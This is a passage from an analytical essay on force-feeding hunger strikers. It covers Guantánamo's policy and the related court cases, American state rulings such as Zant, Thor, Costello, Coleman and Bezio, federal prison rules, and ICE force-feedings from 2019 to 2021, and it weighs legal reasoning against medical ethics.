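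In an internal memo from June 2013, obtained by VICE News, a lawyer at Southern Command wrote that federal law solidly supported force-feeding but did not absolutely require it, so commanders had a choice. In the last paragraph, the lawyer conceded that international law and certain ethical standards never accept force-feeding a mentally competent person. A few months later, government lawyers told a court that the detainees were "incorrect" to say that the practice violated medical ethics.

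### The nurse who refused

In 2014 a Navy nurse who had come to think force-feeding unethical while working at the camp told his superiors that he would no longer take part in it. Detainees told their lawyers, who made the refusal public that July. VICE News described it as the first known conscientious objection to the practice. The nurse was a lieutenant with 18 years' service, and the Navy did not release his name.

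The Navy sent him back to a clinic in New England. He faced a possible hearing before three officers, who could have recommended an "other than honorable" discharge and the loss of his pension. The American Nurses Association supported him, and the Navy dropped its attempt to discharge him in May 2015. He kept his career, but the many months of uncertainty would have discouraged any colleague who was thinking of refusing.

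The nurse's case seemed to depart from the camp's earlier policy. In 2007 the camp's head of nursing had said that staff who objected would be excused and others would do the feeding. The Guantánamo Testimonials Project's *Forced feeding as a matter of standard operating procedure* quotes a spokesman who said that some doctors had declined to take part but gave no number. When VICE News, reporting on the nurse's case, asked whether staff could still opt out, another spokesman would not say.

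In 2013 the camp defended force-feeding by pointing out that dozens of doctors and nurses had done it without objecting. That is weak evidence of professional support. John Edmondson, who had commanded the medical group, told visitors in 2005 that the military screened medical staff before deployment to exclude anyone with ethical objections. Staff who changed their minds at the base had to object to an order.

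### *Al-Adahi* and the limits of judicial review

Detainees challenged the feeding in three main cases and lost each on a different ground. In the first, *Al-Adahi et al v. Bush et al* (2009), Mohammad Bawazir and Zahir Hamdoon asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to end the use of the restraint chair. Bawazir said he no longer resisted the tube, so there was no reason to tie him down. Judge Gladys Kessler denied the request in February 2009.

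Kessler held that she had no power to hear the claim. The Military Commissions Act of 2006 had barred detainees from bringing habeas corpus petitions, which ask a court to test whether a detention is lawful, and from suing over their treatment. The Supreme Court struck down the first bar in 2008, but Kessler thought the second survived and covered the complaint about the restraint chair.

She added that the men would probably lose anyway, because they would have to show "deliberate indifference", meaning that officials knew of a serious risk to them and disregarded it. In her view the government was trying to save their lives, and she wrote, "It is the obligation of the Government to keep them alive." She also thought judges should leave the choice of restraints to people with medical and prison expertise.

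The government said that a feeding normally took less than an hour, but its own logs showed each of the two men in the chair for about two hours on at least one day. In 2005, Kessler had ordered the government to notify lawyers within 24 hours of starting to force-feed their clients. It did not notify these men's lawyers in time, and admitted that it had no formal system for keeping track of court orders. Kessler criticised this but did not treat it as a reason to doubt the government's other assurances.

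Guards used five restraints on Bawazir instead of six because he cooperated. The government said he might become violent again, and Kessler thought that exempting him might show other detainees how to evade the policy. The chair was therefore a rule for every striker, regardless of the risk each one posed.

### *Aamer* and the test for prison rules

In 2013, Shaker Aamer, Ahmed Belbacha and Abu Wa'el Dhiab, all cleared for release, asked for a court order to stop force-feeding altogether. Kessler heard Dhiab's request and again ruled that she had no jurisdiction, but she called force-feeding "a painful, humiliating and degrading process" and pointed out Obama could stop it. Judge Rosemary Collyer, who heard the other two men's requests, said their real complaint was that the government would not let them starve themselves to death.

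The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, joined the cases and decided them in *Aamer v. Obama* in February 2014. Judge David Tatel wrote for a 2–1 majority that detainees could use habeas corpus to challenge their treatment as well as their detention. This removed the obstacle Kessler had relied on in 2009.

But the majority refused to stop the feeding. It assumed, without deciding, that detainees had a constitutional right to refuse treatment. It then applied the test from *Turner v. Safley*, which allows a prison rule to restrict a right if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate prison interest. It accepted preserving life and maintaining order as such interests. Tatel had "no doubt" that force-feeding was painful and raised serious ethical concerns, but said that the court was not "an arbiter of medical ethics".

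The detainees replied that there could be no legitimate interest in keeping someone alive just to detain him indefinitely. The majority rejected this because earlier rulings had held the detention lawful for as long as the conflict lasted. On that reasoning, a man with no release date was in the same position as one serving a fixed sentence. This is legally consistent, but it does not address what the detainees were protesting, which was being held without the trial and release date that a convicted prisoner has.

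The detainees also made a more promising argument, that the camp could wait to force-feed a striker until he was in danger of death or permanent organ damage. The court declined to consider it because it had not been in their opening brief, and noted a medical officer's sworn statement that staff force-fed detainees only when medically necessary. The court left them free to raise it again in the lower court, where they might also show that a hunger strike posed little threat to a camp with such complete control over its inmates.

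### *Dhiab* and the details of feeding

Dhiab went back to Kessler in April 2014 and asked her to change how the camp force-fed him. The government first replied that he had no case because he was not approved for feeding at the time. A week later it started feeding him again.

On 16 May, Kessler temporarily barred the camp from force-feeding Dhiab. He then offered to accept feeding if staff would do it in the base hospital, leave the tube in between feeds and not use the chair, but the Defense Department refused. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Dhiab v. Obama* describes the "anguishing" choice this left Kessler. If she extended the ban, Dhiab would probably die, and if she lifted it, he would go back to the chair. She lifted it. The department could have kept him alive on terms he accepted, so its refusal at that moment protected the method of feeding more than his life.

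Dhiab's demands had narrowed by the hearing in October. He had made clear that he didn't want to die and would comply if he could go to the feeding room in a wheelchair. Although he had not won a ruling, the camp let him have one, promised not to remove him from his cell by force while he cooperated, and stopped using olive oil to lubricate the tubes.

Kessler denied the rest of his requests in November. This time she applied the deliberate indifference test instead of *Turner*, because she thought he was challenging daily medical practice and had identified no constitutional right that it infringed. Judges developed the test for prisoners who are denied medical care. It is poorly suited to a prisoner who objects to care he has refused, since officials can show concern for his health by continuing to feed him.

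The judge accepted that removing the tube daily reduced infection and prevented the problems of 2005. She had called force-feeding painful in 2013, but now found "highly credible evidence" that it rarely was. She had a fuller record by then, and Dhiab's own experts did not disagree. But that evidence included a medical officer's statement that he had tried the tube on himself and found it painless. He could stop at any time, so his experience is weak evidence of how the procedure feels to a detainee in straps. Emad Hassan, whom the camp had force-fed since 2007, told Reprieve that one of his nostrils was permanently blocked and the other extremely painful.

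Staff checked the tube's position by listening with a stethoscope and testing with water. A former senior medical officer at the camp conceded that X-rays were the medical standard, but said that taking them once or twice a day for years would expose detainees to too much radiation. Kessler accepted this argument. She also upheld the use of the five-point chair, citing Dhiab's "history of violent and disruptive behavior", according to Courthouse News.

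Two of Dhiab's objections concerned who decided to force-feed him and when. Midpage's *Dhiab v. Obama* (2014), a summary of the ruling, reports that Judge Kessler saw the weight limits as triggers for further medical review and was satisfied that doctors had to find feeding necessary before the commander approved it. That requirement answers the objection that the commander could order feeding on his own, but it does not make the doctors independent of him.

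The government sent Dhiab to Uruguay in December 2014, and his appeal lapsed. No higher court reviewed Kessler's findings on the restraint chair or the feeding tube.

### The videotapes

The camp had filmed guards taking Dhiab from his cell and staff force-feeding him. Kessler made the government hand the tapes to his lawyers in May 2014, and 16 news organisations asked her to release them. In October she agreed, provided that the government first removed anything identifying its staff.

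The government appealed, and in March 2017 the appeals court unanimously ruled that the tapes should stay secret. The judges accepted that enemies could use the tapes as propaganda and that images of the camp's interior could endanger it, but they disagreed about the public's right of access. According to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Dhiab v. Obama*, one judge thought the public had no such right in habeas cases, another thought it probably had none to sealed material the court had not relied on, and the third thought a right probably existed but security outweighed it. The public therefore has only written and spoken descriptions of the feeding, from people with a stake in the dispute.

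### Less force-feeding from 2017

In September 2017 detainees reported that the camp had largely stopped force-feeding. Rabbani, who had been on strike since 2013, wrote in Reprieve's *Close Guantánamo Update Ahmed Rabbani* that a new senior medical officer had arrived and that staff stopped tube-feeding strikers on 20 September. He also said that staff were no longer monitoring long-term strikers' health, according to Worthington's *My new article for Al Jazeera English* (2017). The camp then held 41 detainees, at least four of whom had been on strike since 2013, according to Reprieve's *Hunger strike at Guantanamo Bay* (2017).

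The Pentagon denied that the policy was new. Its spokesman, Major Ben Sakrisson, said that the camp had sometimes fed strikers by tube, with their agreement, to preserve their dignity, and that this might have encouraged further strikes. He said that in future it would enforce "the pre-existing standard of medical necessity" (News Sniffer's *Military Is Waiting Longer Before Force-Feeding Hunger Strikers, Detainees Say*, a copy of a New York Times report). But in *Aamer* the government had relied on a sworn statement that it already fed detainees only when medically necessary. Sakrisson's explanation implies that it had fed some of them before it was medically necessary, as the detainees had tried to argue.

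David Remes, a lawyer for several detainees, accused the military of "playing chicken" by withholding food and medical care until a striker's organs were in danger. If the camp had stopped only the feeding of competent men who refused it, it would have moved closer to the Malta declaration and to British practice since 1974. Withholding medical monitoring as well would be neglect, as it would in a British prison. The evidence that the camp withheld monitoring comes from detainees and their lawyers, and the Pentagon's explanation covers only the feeding.

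The change shows how much feeding policy depended on the camp's commanders. In 2006 they made feeding harsher, and the number of strikers fell. In 2017, according to Sakrisson, they force-fed strikers less readily to avoid encouraging strikes. They justified both policies on grounds of medical necessity, and no judge ordered either. By January 2025, transfers to other countries had reduced the camp's population to 15, too few for a strike on the scale of 2013.

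## American courts and prisoners who refuse food

American courts have usually let prisons force-feed hunger strikers, as the Defense Department pointed out when it defended the practice at Guantánamo. But judges in Georgia, California and Florida have ruled for prisoners. Two of those prisoners were protesting where the state held them, and a man protesting for the same reason later lost in New York. The rulings differ mostly in how much proof each court required before letting a prison override a competent prisoner's refusal.

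### What a free adult may refuse

American doctors who treat a competent adult without consent commit battery, even if they treat the patient skillfully. The right to consent implies a right to refuse, which judges have applied to feeding tubes as well as surgery. In 1986, Elizabeth Bouvia, a 28-year-old woman with quadriplegia and severe cerebral palsy, won an order requiring a public hospital to remove her nasogastric tube (*Bouvia v. Superior Court (Glenchur)*, California Court of Appeal). Four years later, in a case about a woman in a vegetative state, the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the federal constitution lets a competent person refuse life-saving food and water.

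Even a free hunger striker has this right. Connecticut's highest court said so in 2012, in the course of ruling against a prisoner. For prisoners, courts usually weigh the refusal against five interests of the state:

- **Preserving life**, both the prisoner's own and respect for life in general.
- **Preventing suicide**, if the court regards the fast as one.
- **Protecting third parties**, usually the prisoner's young children.
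- **Medical integrity**, meaning that the law should not make doctors act against their professional ethics.
- **Prison order**, which covers security, discipline and the use of staff and money.

American courts generally weigh a prisoner's right to refuse food against five state interests: preserving life, preventing suicide, protecting third parties such as the prisoner's children, upholding medical ethics, and keeping order in the prison. Hospitals raise the first four against patients outside prison too, and often lose, but the fifth applies only to prisoners. Judges also tend to give the first two more weight in custody, because prison officials have a legal duty to look after people who cannot go elsewhere for care, and prisoners' families can sue if staff ignore a suicide risk.

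Some judges add that a hunger striker causes his own danger. New York's highest court let a Jehovah's Witness refuse a blood transfusion that might save her life. It later explained that childbirth had caused her injuries, whereas a hunger striker is healthy until he stops eating. The difference is real, but it can't explain why prisoners lose, because a hunger striker who isn't in custody also causes his own danger.

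### The *Turner* test

*Turner v. Safley* (1987), whose test the D.C. Circuit applied to Guantánamo, was a Supreme Court case about letters and marriages in Missouri prisons. To decide whether a restriction is reasonably related to a legitimate prison purpose, judges ask four questions:

1. Does the restriction have a rational connection to that purpose?
2. Does the prisoner have other ways to exercise the right?
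3. How would allowing it affect guards, other prisoners and resources?
4. Is there an easy alternative that would cost the prison almost nothing?

Judges defer to prison officials' predictions about security and don't require them to choose the least restrictive option. This standard is much easier for the state to meet than the usual one for fundamental rights, which requires it to prove a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means.

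Courts disagree about whether *Turner* governs a decision to force-feed a particular prisoner or only general prison rules. In *McNabb* (2008), Washington's Supreme Court thought it did not govern individual decisions and required the state to show a compelling interest, but still let the prison feed a man who had not eaten voluntarily for over five months. A state can therefore win without *Turner*, although *Turner* makes its case easier.

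### Three rulings for prisoners

Ted Anthony Prevatte stopped eating in a Georgia prison on 29 October 1981. He believed other prisoners planned to kill him under what he called a "racial contract", and he wanted a transfer to North Carolina. Nobody had tried to harm him in his four weeks at that prison, and he couldn't name anyone who meant to. Doctors still found him sane, and expected him to die within three weeks of a November hearing if he kept fasting.

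In *Zant v. Prevatte* (1982), a unanimous Georgia Supreme Court held that officials could neither feed Prevatte nor examine him against his will. The state had relied on its duty to protect prisoners and its interest in preserving life. The trial judge replied that Prevatte had once been under a death sentence, and that by the state's reasoning it could have kept him alive to execute him later. Justice Weltner, writing for the Supreme Court, affirmed the trial judge's decision. Because Prevatte was competent and had no one who depended on him financially, his right of privacy outweighed the state's interest in his life.

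Howard Andrews was serving life in California when he jumped or fell from a wall in 1991 and became paralysed below the shoulders. He then intermittently refused food and medicine, though not in protest, and lost 39 pounds. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), his doctor, Daniel Thor, feared being sued for battery if he treated Andrews and for wrongful death if he didn't. Thor asked for permission to insert a feeding tube surgically.

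In *Thor v. Superior Court (Andrews)* (1993), Justice Arabian wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that Andrews could refuse. A state statute let officials take away prisoners' rights only where security or public protection required it, and Thor had offered no evidence of a threat to either. Arabian also rejected the idea that a prisoner's constitutional right to medical care obliges him to accept it. He allowed that a prison might show a need to intervene in another case, but that need could not be "a matter of conjecture".

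The English judge in *Robb* drew on the Californian decision in *Thor* the following year, but *Thor* is of only limited help to American hunger strikers. The prisoner, Andrews, had an incurable condition that the proposed surgery could not reverse. Justice Arabian distinguished him from someone who deliberately sets his own death in motion, and said that a prisoner may not refuse treatment to gain a better placement. The court was stricter about procedure, holding that the first hearing violated due process because it was held ex parte, without Andrews, when there was no real emergency.

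The clearest victory for a protester was Michael Costello's in Florida. Costello, who had been serving life for murder since 1969, began fasting in January 1995 to protest his transfer to another prison and what he thought was a false disciplinary report against a chaplain. He represented himself at a two-day hearing. The prison's only witness, a doctor, said that if death became imminent he would have Costello strapped down and fed through the nose.

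In *Singletary v. Costello*, Chief Judge Gunther (1996) applied the privacy clause in Florida's constitution, which is broader than the federal right and required the state to prove a compelling interest. The state couldn't rely on preventing suicide, because Costello, the prisoner, wanted change and not death, or on protecting dependents, because he had no young children. It had presented no evidence on medical ethics or prison order. The only remaining interest was preserving life, which the court held was not enough by itself, though it warned that a state with better evidence might win. Costello had by then ended his fast, after the chaplain wrote urging him to stop for scriptural reasons.

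### Chapman and Caulk

Mark David Chapman was serving 20 years to life in New York for murdering John Lennon when Georgia's court decided *Zant*. That month the state moved him to a psychiatric centre, whose director, Martin Von Holden, obtained an order to force-feed him. Chapman appealed on grounds of privacy and free expression. The New York Appellate Division (1982) upheld the order in *Von Holden v. Chapman*, relying on the state's obligation to protect the health and welfare of people in its custody. Justice Denman declined to follow *Zant* because the Georgia judges had relied on cases about refusing radical surgery or similar treatment.

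Caulk, a New Hampshire prisoner, fasted because he preferred death to life in prison and wanted to "die with dignity". In *In re Caulk* (1984), the state's Supreme Court held that preserving life, preventing suicide and maintaining an effective criminal justice system outweighed his privacy. His case is the easiest of these to call suicide, since he intended to die and made no demand. But the court also said that officials would lose control if any prisoner could escape their authority by announcing a fast, and that reasoning would apply equally to a protester.

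### William Coleman's strike

William Coleman was serving eight years in Connecticut for sexual assault in a spousal relationship and unlawful restraint, according to the trial ruling, *Theresa C. Lantz, Commissioner, Department of Correction v. William B. Coleman*. He maintained his innocence and had not seen his two sons since his conviction in 2005. On 17 September 2007, about two weeks after losing an appeal, he stopped eating to protest criminal and family courts he considered corrupt. Every evaluation found him competent, and nobody diagnosed him as suicidal.

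Justice Norcott (2012) gives the medical history in *Commissioner of Correction v. Coleman*. Coleman weighed 237 pounds (about 108 kilograms) when he began his hunger strike and 162 pounds by January 2008. That month, a judge granted the prison commissioner a temporary injunction allowing force-feeding if it became medically necessary. A total fast would almost certainly have killed Coleman by then, but he survived because at times he accepted milk, juice or liquid supplements.

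A year into the strike, Coleman decided that it needed to be "cranked up" and stopped drinking as well. On 22 September 2008 Edward Blanchette, the prison system's clinical director, ordered forced intravenous fluids. Staff restrained Coleman to give him the fluids, although he had a living will refusing such treatment, according to the ACLU of Connecticut, a civil liberties group that represented him. In October his potassium fell, which put him at risk of an irregular heartbeat, and he asked to see a priest. He weighed 129 pounds, 46 per cent less than when he began.

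Blanchette offered him liquid nourishment once more on 23 October. Coleman declined, and staff fed him by nasogastric tube that day and again on 27 October. He then went back to drinking supplements and reached 154 pounds by December. The opinion records only these two tube feedings in a strike that had lasted more than four years when the court ruled. The injunction still mattered after them because it let staff repeat the feeding whenever his life was at risk. Nalpathanchil (2012) reported in *State Supreme Court Rules Prisoners Can Be Force-Fed* that Coleman was on hunger strike again when the judgment came out in March 2012.

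Coleman said the pain of the feeding was excruciating, and his lawyer told the justices that staff strapped him into a chair and forced the tube down. The trial judge found that a tube does not usually cause pain, that it had kinked both times because Coleman twisted, and that it had not injured him. Part of the evidence was that medical students practise the procedure on one another, but that, like the Guantánamo medical officer's trial of the tube on himself, is a poor guide to feeding a man who resists.

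The danger to Coleman's life was much less in doubt. Blanchette had judged him at growing risk of sudden death, and the trial judge found that he would have died without the fluids and the tube. After a full trial, the judge made the injunction permanent but required staff to ask Coleman each time whether he meant to resist, and allowed them to restrain him only if he did.

### How Coleman lost

Norcott and his colleagues unanimously upheld the injunction. Coleman was otherwise healthy, so feeding would make him well again, which it could not do for Andrews in California. Coleman testified that he did not want to die but would accept the risk. The court held that the interest in preventing suicide still applied, because the only event he had said would end the strike was a vague "vindication". It also counted his sons as third parties, although they were estranged from him, because he might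 have to support them after his release.

Connecticut won the power to force-feed Coleman without establishing the state's interest in medical integrity. Witnesses disagreed about what medical ethics required of his doctors, so the trial judge found that interest unproven, and the commissioner did not appeal on that point.

Norcott then applied *Turner*. He found that Coleman could express his views through letters, websites, his lawyers' press releases and the courts, and that these alternatives only had to be available, not successful. This reasoning works for free speech but works badly for a right to be left alone, as Norcott acknowledged in a footnote, because a prisoner who is force-fed has no other way to exercise that right. He answered that Coleman could have drunk enough to stay alive and refused only solid food. But to avoid the tube this way, Coleman would have had to give up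 the refusal that it was meant to overcome.

Coleman also argued that international law forbade force-feeding, citing the Tokyo and Malta declarations. Norcott pointed out that the World Medical Association, which issued them, claims no power to make law. A practice binds American courts as customary international law only if states widely follow it because they feel legally obliged to, and he found no such practice of forbidding force-feeding. Canadian law barred prison officials from directing the force-feeding of a prisoner who had understood the consequences when he began his fast, and Finland followed the Tokyo declaration. Spain and Sweden, however, allowed involuntary feeding when life or health was in immediate danger, and the European Court of Human Rights had accepted it in some circumstances. The American judges who had relied on the declarations had done so in a dissent, a concurrence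 and a trial decision that an appeal court reversed.

The court's answer to the legal claim is sound, but it does not address whether the doctors acted ethically. The declarations were most relevant to the interest in medical integrity, which the court never weighed because the commissioner had dropped it. Norcott accepted that international law might carry more weight against feeding meant as punishment or done with excessive force. The national ACLU asked the UN Special Rapporteur on Torture to examine Coleman's treatment.

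### Leroy Dorsey and the charge of manipulation

Leroy Dorsey went on hunger strike three times in New York prisons in 2010. The first time, he wanted a transfer. A judge denied the prison's request for an order to force-feed him, and he started eating again. The prison system later moved him. In October, at his new prison, he stopped eating to demand another transfer and publicise alleged mistreatment. By late November he weighed 147 pounds, down from 241 before the first strike.

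The hearing took place a day after the prison applied for an order. Dorsey's newly assigned lawyer had not seen the medical records, and the judge refused him time to get them. Dorsey had asked for Ensure, a nutritional drink, but the prison withheld it from strikers in case it prolonged their fasts. According to *Matter of Bezio v Dorsey*, the New York Courts ruling on his first appeal, prisoners could have supplements only after the department had won an order to force-feed them, and only if they also ate solid food. The judge authorised force-feeding unless Dorsey took both, which he did, and staff never used the tube.

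In *Matter of Bezio v Dorsey* (2013), New York's highest court voted 4–2 to uphold the order to force-feed Dorsey. Judge Graffeo, writing for the majority, thought his denial that he was suicidal was irrelevant, since guards would not be expected to accept such a denial from an inmate who had slit his wrists. She applied *Turner* and described the strike as an attempt to "strong-arm" the prison into granting something he had no right to. Chief Judge Lippman dissented, arguing that all civil disobedience is manipulative and that manipulation alone could not justify force-feeding.

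The record supports the charge against Dorsey, who had gone on hunger strike for a transfer before and later received one. Costello testified that two earlier strikes had made Florida's prison department correct its mistakes. But Costello's case also shows that a prisoner who applies pressure may have a genuine grievance. The charge doesn't fit Coleman well, because he asked nothing of the prison, and it doesn't fit Caulk at all.

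Prisoners can lose in court whether or not they make a specific demand. The court in Dorsey's case treated his demand as manipulation, while Coleman's lack of a definite demand helped the court treat his strike as suicide. To satisfy both courts, a prisoner would have to protest for a specific goal without pressuring anyone to grant it, but a hunger strike is usually meant to apply that pressure.

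Graffeo also made an argument stronger than her dislike of Dorsey's tactics. She wrote that without force-feeding, the prison could only let a man die or give in, and giving in would encourage countless others. This explains why officials want the power to force-feed. But a prison that can tolerate a death can refuse the demand, as British governments have done, so the argument depends on whether a death would make the prison unmanageable. In Dorsey's case, the prison could also have given him the drink he had asked for, which kept him alive once the judge ordered it.

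### Would a death cause disorder?

The seven courts had very different amounts of evidence on this point:

| Case | Evidence of disorder | Force-feeding |
|---|---|---|
| *Zant*, Georgia 1982 | None; the state relied on its duty of care and the value of life | Refused |
| *Von Holden*, New York 1982 | Findings of disruption, resentment among inmates and imitation | Allowed |
| *Caulk*, New Hampshire 1984 | Reasoning about what prisoners might do if fasting freed them from control | Allowed |
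| *Thor*, California 1993 | None offered | Refused |
| *Costello*, Florida 1996 | None presented | Refused |
| *Coleman*, Connecticut 2012 | Testimony from two senior officials, and one imitator | Allowed |
| *Bezio*, New York 2013 | None heard; the court relied on earlier rulings | Allowed |

Connecticut made the fullest case for force-feeding. Brian Murphy, deputy director of the prison system, and Suzanne Ducate, director of psychiatric services, drew on long experience of how prisoners react to suicides. Ducate estimated a more than 70 per cent chance that prisoners would react similarly if Coleman died, and predicted further hunger strikes and suicide attempts. One prisoner had already copied Coleman to draw attention to his own complaint. Coleman had also spent much of his strike in one of only 124 infirmary beds for about 20,000 prisoners.

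The argument's weak point is that nobody had yet died on hunger strike in a Connecticut prison, so Murphy and Ducate were reasoning from other suicides. A slow death that the prisoner had repeatedly chosen might affect the wing differently. Coleman's expert, a prison consultant, doubted that other inmates would copy Coleman, though he agreed that inmates expect staff to step in. The trial judge in Costello's case had also found it hard to imagine inmates rushing to imitate such a death, according to Prison Legal News' *FL Prisoner Has Right to Die*. The cost of monitoring is also an uncertain argument for feeding, because a striker kept alive can occupy his bed for years.

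Evidence from prisons that did not force-feed would have been more useful. England had not force-fed competent strikers for decades, and Canada had a statute on the subject, but Norcott cited both only on the question of international agreement. Not all of that evidence would have favoured Coleman. In Northern Ireland in 1981, men kept joining the strike after others had died, though unlike Coleman, who was acting alone, they belonged to a disciplined political movement.

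In *Bezio*, the prison tried to introduce evidence of disorder, but Dorsey's lawyer objected and the trial judge excluded it. Graffeo reasonably held that Dorsey could not benefit from a gap in the evidence that he had created, and that officials need not wait for a disturbance before acting. She filled the gap with other courts' conclusions, including a passage from *Coleman* that summarised what Murphy and Ducate had said about Connecticut. Lippman objected that a court should have evidence about the prisoner in front of it, particularly as Dorsey had spent most of his fast in a medical unit, away from the general population. He was right that hearing a witness would have taken little effort. Under the majority's approach, a prison only has to show that the fast endangers the striker's life, and the court will presume the threat to order.

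Later judges have applied these precedents broadly. In January 2014, Judge Peck (2014) applied the *Coleman* standard to Alvarez, a Connecticut inmate, and authorised tube feeding, intravenous fluids and resuscitation over his objection, provided staff first gave him a chance to consent. In a ruling published by the New York Courts in 2016, an appeal court relied on *Bezio* to uphold an order that let officials force-feed a repeat hunger striker for the rest of his imprisonment.

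### Feeding without an individual hearing

Federal prisons do not need a judge's permission to force-feed a hunger striker. Bennett (1983) noted in *Privacy and Procedural Due Process Rights of Hunger Striking Prisoners* that the federal government and several states already had regulations authorising force-feeding. Under the federal regulation, staff treat a prisoner as a hunger striker once they have seen him go without food for more than about 72 hours. Medical staff examine him, arrange a psychological or psychiatric evaluation, and check his weight and vital signs daily. Officers keep bringing three meals a day to his cell and remove any food he has bought.

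When a prison physician decides the fast threatens the prisoner's life or health, staff must explain the risks and try to persuade him to accept treatment. If that fails, or if there is no time, the physician may order treatment without consent. The regulation makes no exception for competent prisoners and requires neither a hearing nor an outside doctor. A prisoner who objects has to sue, possibly after the feeding has started. The threshold can be low in practice, and AELE's *Law Library of Case Summaries* records an appeal court upholding force-feeding after only nine days without food.

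On 8 July 2013, about 30,000 California prisoners began refusing meals, mainly to protest against indefinite solitary confinement at Pelican Bay and other prisons. By mid-August fewer than 150 were still fasting. State policy, in line with *Thor*, was to respect a competent prisoner's refusal, and some strikers had signed requests not to be resuscitated.

On 19 August Thelton Henderson, the federal judge supervising medical care in the state's prisons, allowed doctors to feed strikers at risk of imminent death, including men who had recently signed such requests. State officials, the court-appointed receiver in charge of prison health care and lawyers for prisoners in the wider medical case had jointly asked for the order. Officials said gang leaders had coerced some of the strikers. The strike ended on 5 September, after two state legislators promised hearings on solitary confinement.

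The Malta declaration rightly accepts that coercion is a good reason to doubt a signed refusal. But a doctor should judge this for each striker individually, after speaking to him alone. Henderson's order covered a group of strikers, who had no individual hearings. It also cast doubt on their refusals because they had signed them recently, although a striker has good reason to sign one early in the strike, while his mind is clear. Twenty years earlier, California's Supreme Court had criticised the lack of a hearing in Andrews's case.

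In 2025 Florida enacted a procedure with much stronger safeguards. Under Florida Statutes' *Management and treatment for self-injurious behaviors* (2025), a warden who wants to treat a competent prisoner against his will must ask a court for an order. The prisoner gets notice, a lawyer with access to his medical records, and a hearing within five days. The state must prove a compelling interest by clear and convincing evidence, and the judge considers the same interests as in *Costello*. Any order may do no more than remove a threat to other people or to prison security.

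It is unclear whether this law covers hunger strikes. The legislature listed cutting, reopening wounds and swallowing objects as examples of self-injury but did not mention refusing food. A warden could argue that a fast also harms the body without being intended to kill. If a court agreed, the warden would still have to prove that the striker endangered someone else or the running of the prison, which Florida's officials failed to prove against Costello.

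## Immigration detention in the United States from 2019 to 2026

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains immigrants, normally asks a federal judge for permission before it force-feeds a hunger striker, which federal prisons don't have to do. ICE detainees are in civil custody, meaning the agency holds them while officials and courts decide whether to deport them, not as a punishment. They formally have more protection than convicted prisoners, but they have no general right to a lawyer at public expense, so the judge may hear only from the government.

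According to PBS, ICE counts a detainee as a hunger striker after nine consecutive refused meals, as the military did at Guantánamo. Uno TV's *Huelgas de hambre en centros de ICE han terminado en alimentación forzada*, a Mexican news report, says the agency's detention standards then require staff to record the detainee's weight and vital signs at least every 24 hours and make reasonable efforts to persuade him to accept treatment. Under those standards, staff may treat him by force only after the clinical medical authority has found his life or health at risk, and ICE's policy is to seek a court order first. PBS reported in 2019 that federal courts had not settled whether the law requires such an order, and that practice varied by district.

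### El Paso in 2019

In January 2019 ICE was feeding six men through nasal tubes at its processing centre in El Paso, Texas. It acknowledged that 11 people there were refusing food, some for more than a month (MundoNow, *Huelga de hambre en un centro de ICE en El Paso*, 2026). The number of men on tubes later rose to nine. A relative of two of them told the Associated Press that they had persistent nosebleeds and vomited several times a day (Human Rights Watch, 2019).

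A doctor who treated hunger strikers at the centre testified that her patients were competent. That would have ruled out force-feeding under the Malta declaration, but it did not settle the matter in an American court. The United Nations human rights office warned that the feeding could violate the Convention Against Torture. The judge later reversed the authorisation. Courthouse News reports that ICE stopped the force-feeding within weeks, after a public outcry and a congressional inquiry, so the effect of the ruling is hard to separate from that of the publicity.

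By the summer, ICE was again treating hunger strikers in El Paso by force. The Justice Department went to court over four men. Three Indian asylum seekers were then put on IV drips against their will as they approached their third week without food, according to their lawyer. ICE would not comment on her claim.

Ajay Kumar, another Indian asylum seeker, wanted to be released and had been on hunger strike for more than a month when the government asked a judge for permission to force-feed him and three other men, according to The Texas Tribune's *A 2019 force-feeding of an Indian asylum-seeker* (2022). The judge agreed. On 14 August, 37 days after Kumar's last meal, five guards in riot gear entered the clinic where he lay in bed, according to Mannon and Olivares's (2022) description of ICE's video.

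Kumar later said that the tube got stuck on the way in and that he bled from his mouth and nose. An X-ray showed that staff had placed it wrongly. They asked whether he wanted to end his strike, he said no, and they tried again, which he found more painful. A second X-ray showed that they had placed it wrongly again. Kumar's account appears in *Force-Feeding ICE Detainees* (Wilkins, 2026).

Doctors at Guantánamo did not use X-rays to check that feeding tubes were in place, because daily scans over several years would have exposed detainees to too much radiation. Staff there listened with a stethoscope and tested with water, and Judge Kessler accepted that. If Kumar's account is accurate, staff in El Paso misplaced the tube twice in one session, and feed given through a misplaced tube can enter the lungs. The question they asked him between attempts also pressured him to eat, whatever they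 intended, because he had just learned how much the next attempt would hurt.

The Intercept, an American news site, requested the video in January 2020 with Kumar's consent. ICE refused at first and released it only after the site sued, obscuring every face but Kumar's, according to Common Dreams (2022). The public can watch this feeding, but the Guantánamo tapes remain secret. Courts often issued the orders for such feedings under seal, according to The Intercept (2022).

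### The 2021 report on earlier strikes

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Physicians for Human Rights, a medical campaign group, published *Behind Closed Doors* in June 2021. They had obtained more than 10,000 pages of government documents through freedom of information requests. According to the ACLU, the documents covered hunger strikes by at least 1,378 people from 74 countries, in 62 detention centres, between 2013 and 2017. The ACLU's *First-of-Its-Kind Report Reveals ICE’s Abuses Against Hunger Strikers* says the researchers also interviewed six people who had gone on hunger strike during the pandemic in 2020.

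The documents revealed that ICE had sought orders for involuntary treatment under President Obama, years earlier than the public knew. Just Security lists at least six court cases from 2015 to 2017, a previously unknown force-feeding in 2016, and an allegation that staff forced a urinary catheter on a striker in 2015. Six cases is few compared with well over a thousand strikers, consistent with the general pattern that most food refusals end early. Judges occasionally turned ICE down. In July 2017, one refused to let it restrain and force-feed an Iraqi in Arizona who wanted to be housed with other Chaldean Christians.

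The more serious charge, that ICE punished people for striking, comes from the interviews. John Otieno, an East African asylum seeker, lost 28 pounds. According to the report, ICE locked him in a freezing room, force-fed him through the nose and moved him between three centres (Common Dreams (2021)). Six interviews with people the researchers selected cannot show how common such treatment was.

Matthew Wynia, a physician who reviewed the report, told CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, that "you cannot force-feed" someone who has decision-making capacity. This matches the medical ethics of the Malta declaration but is wrong as a description of what American courts allow.

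### Requests, orders and feedings since 2025

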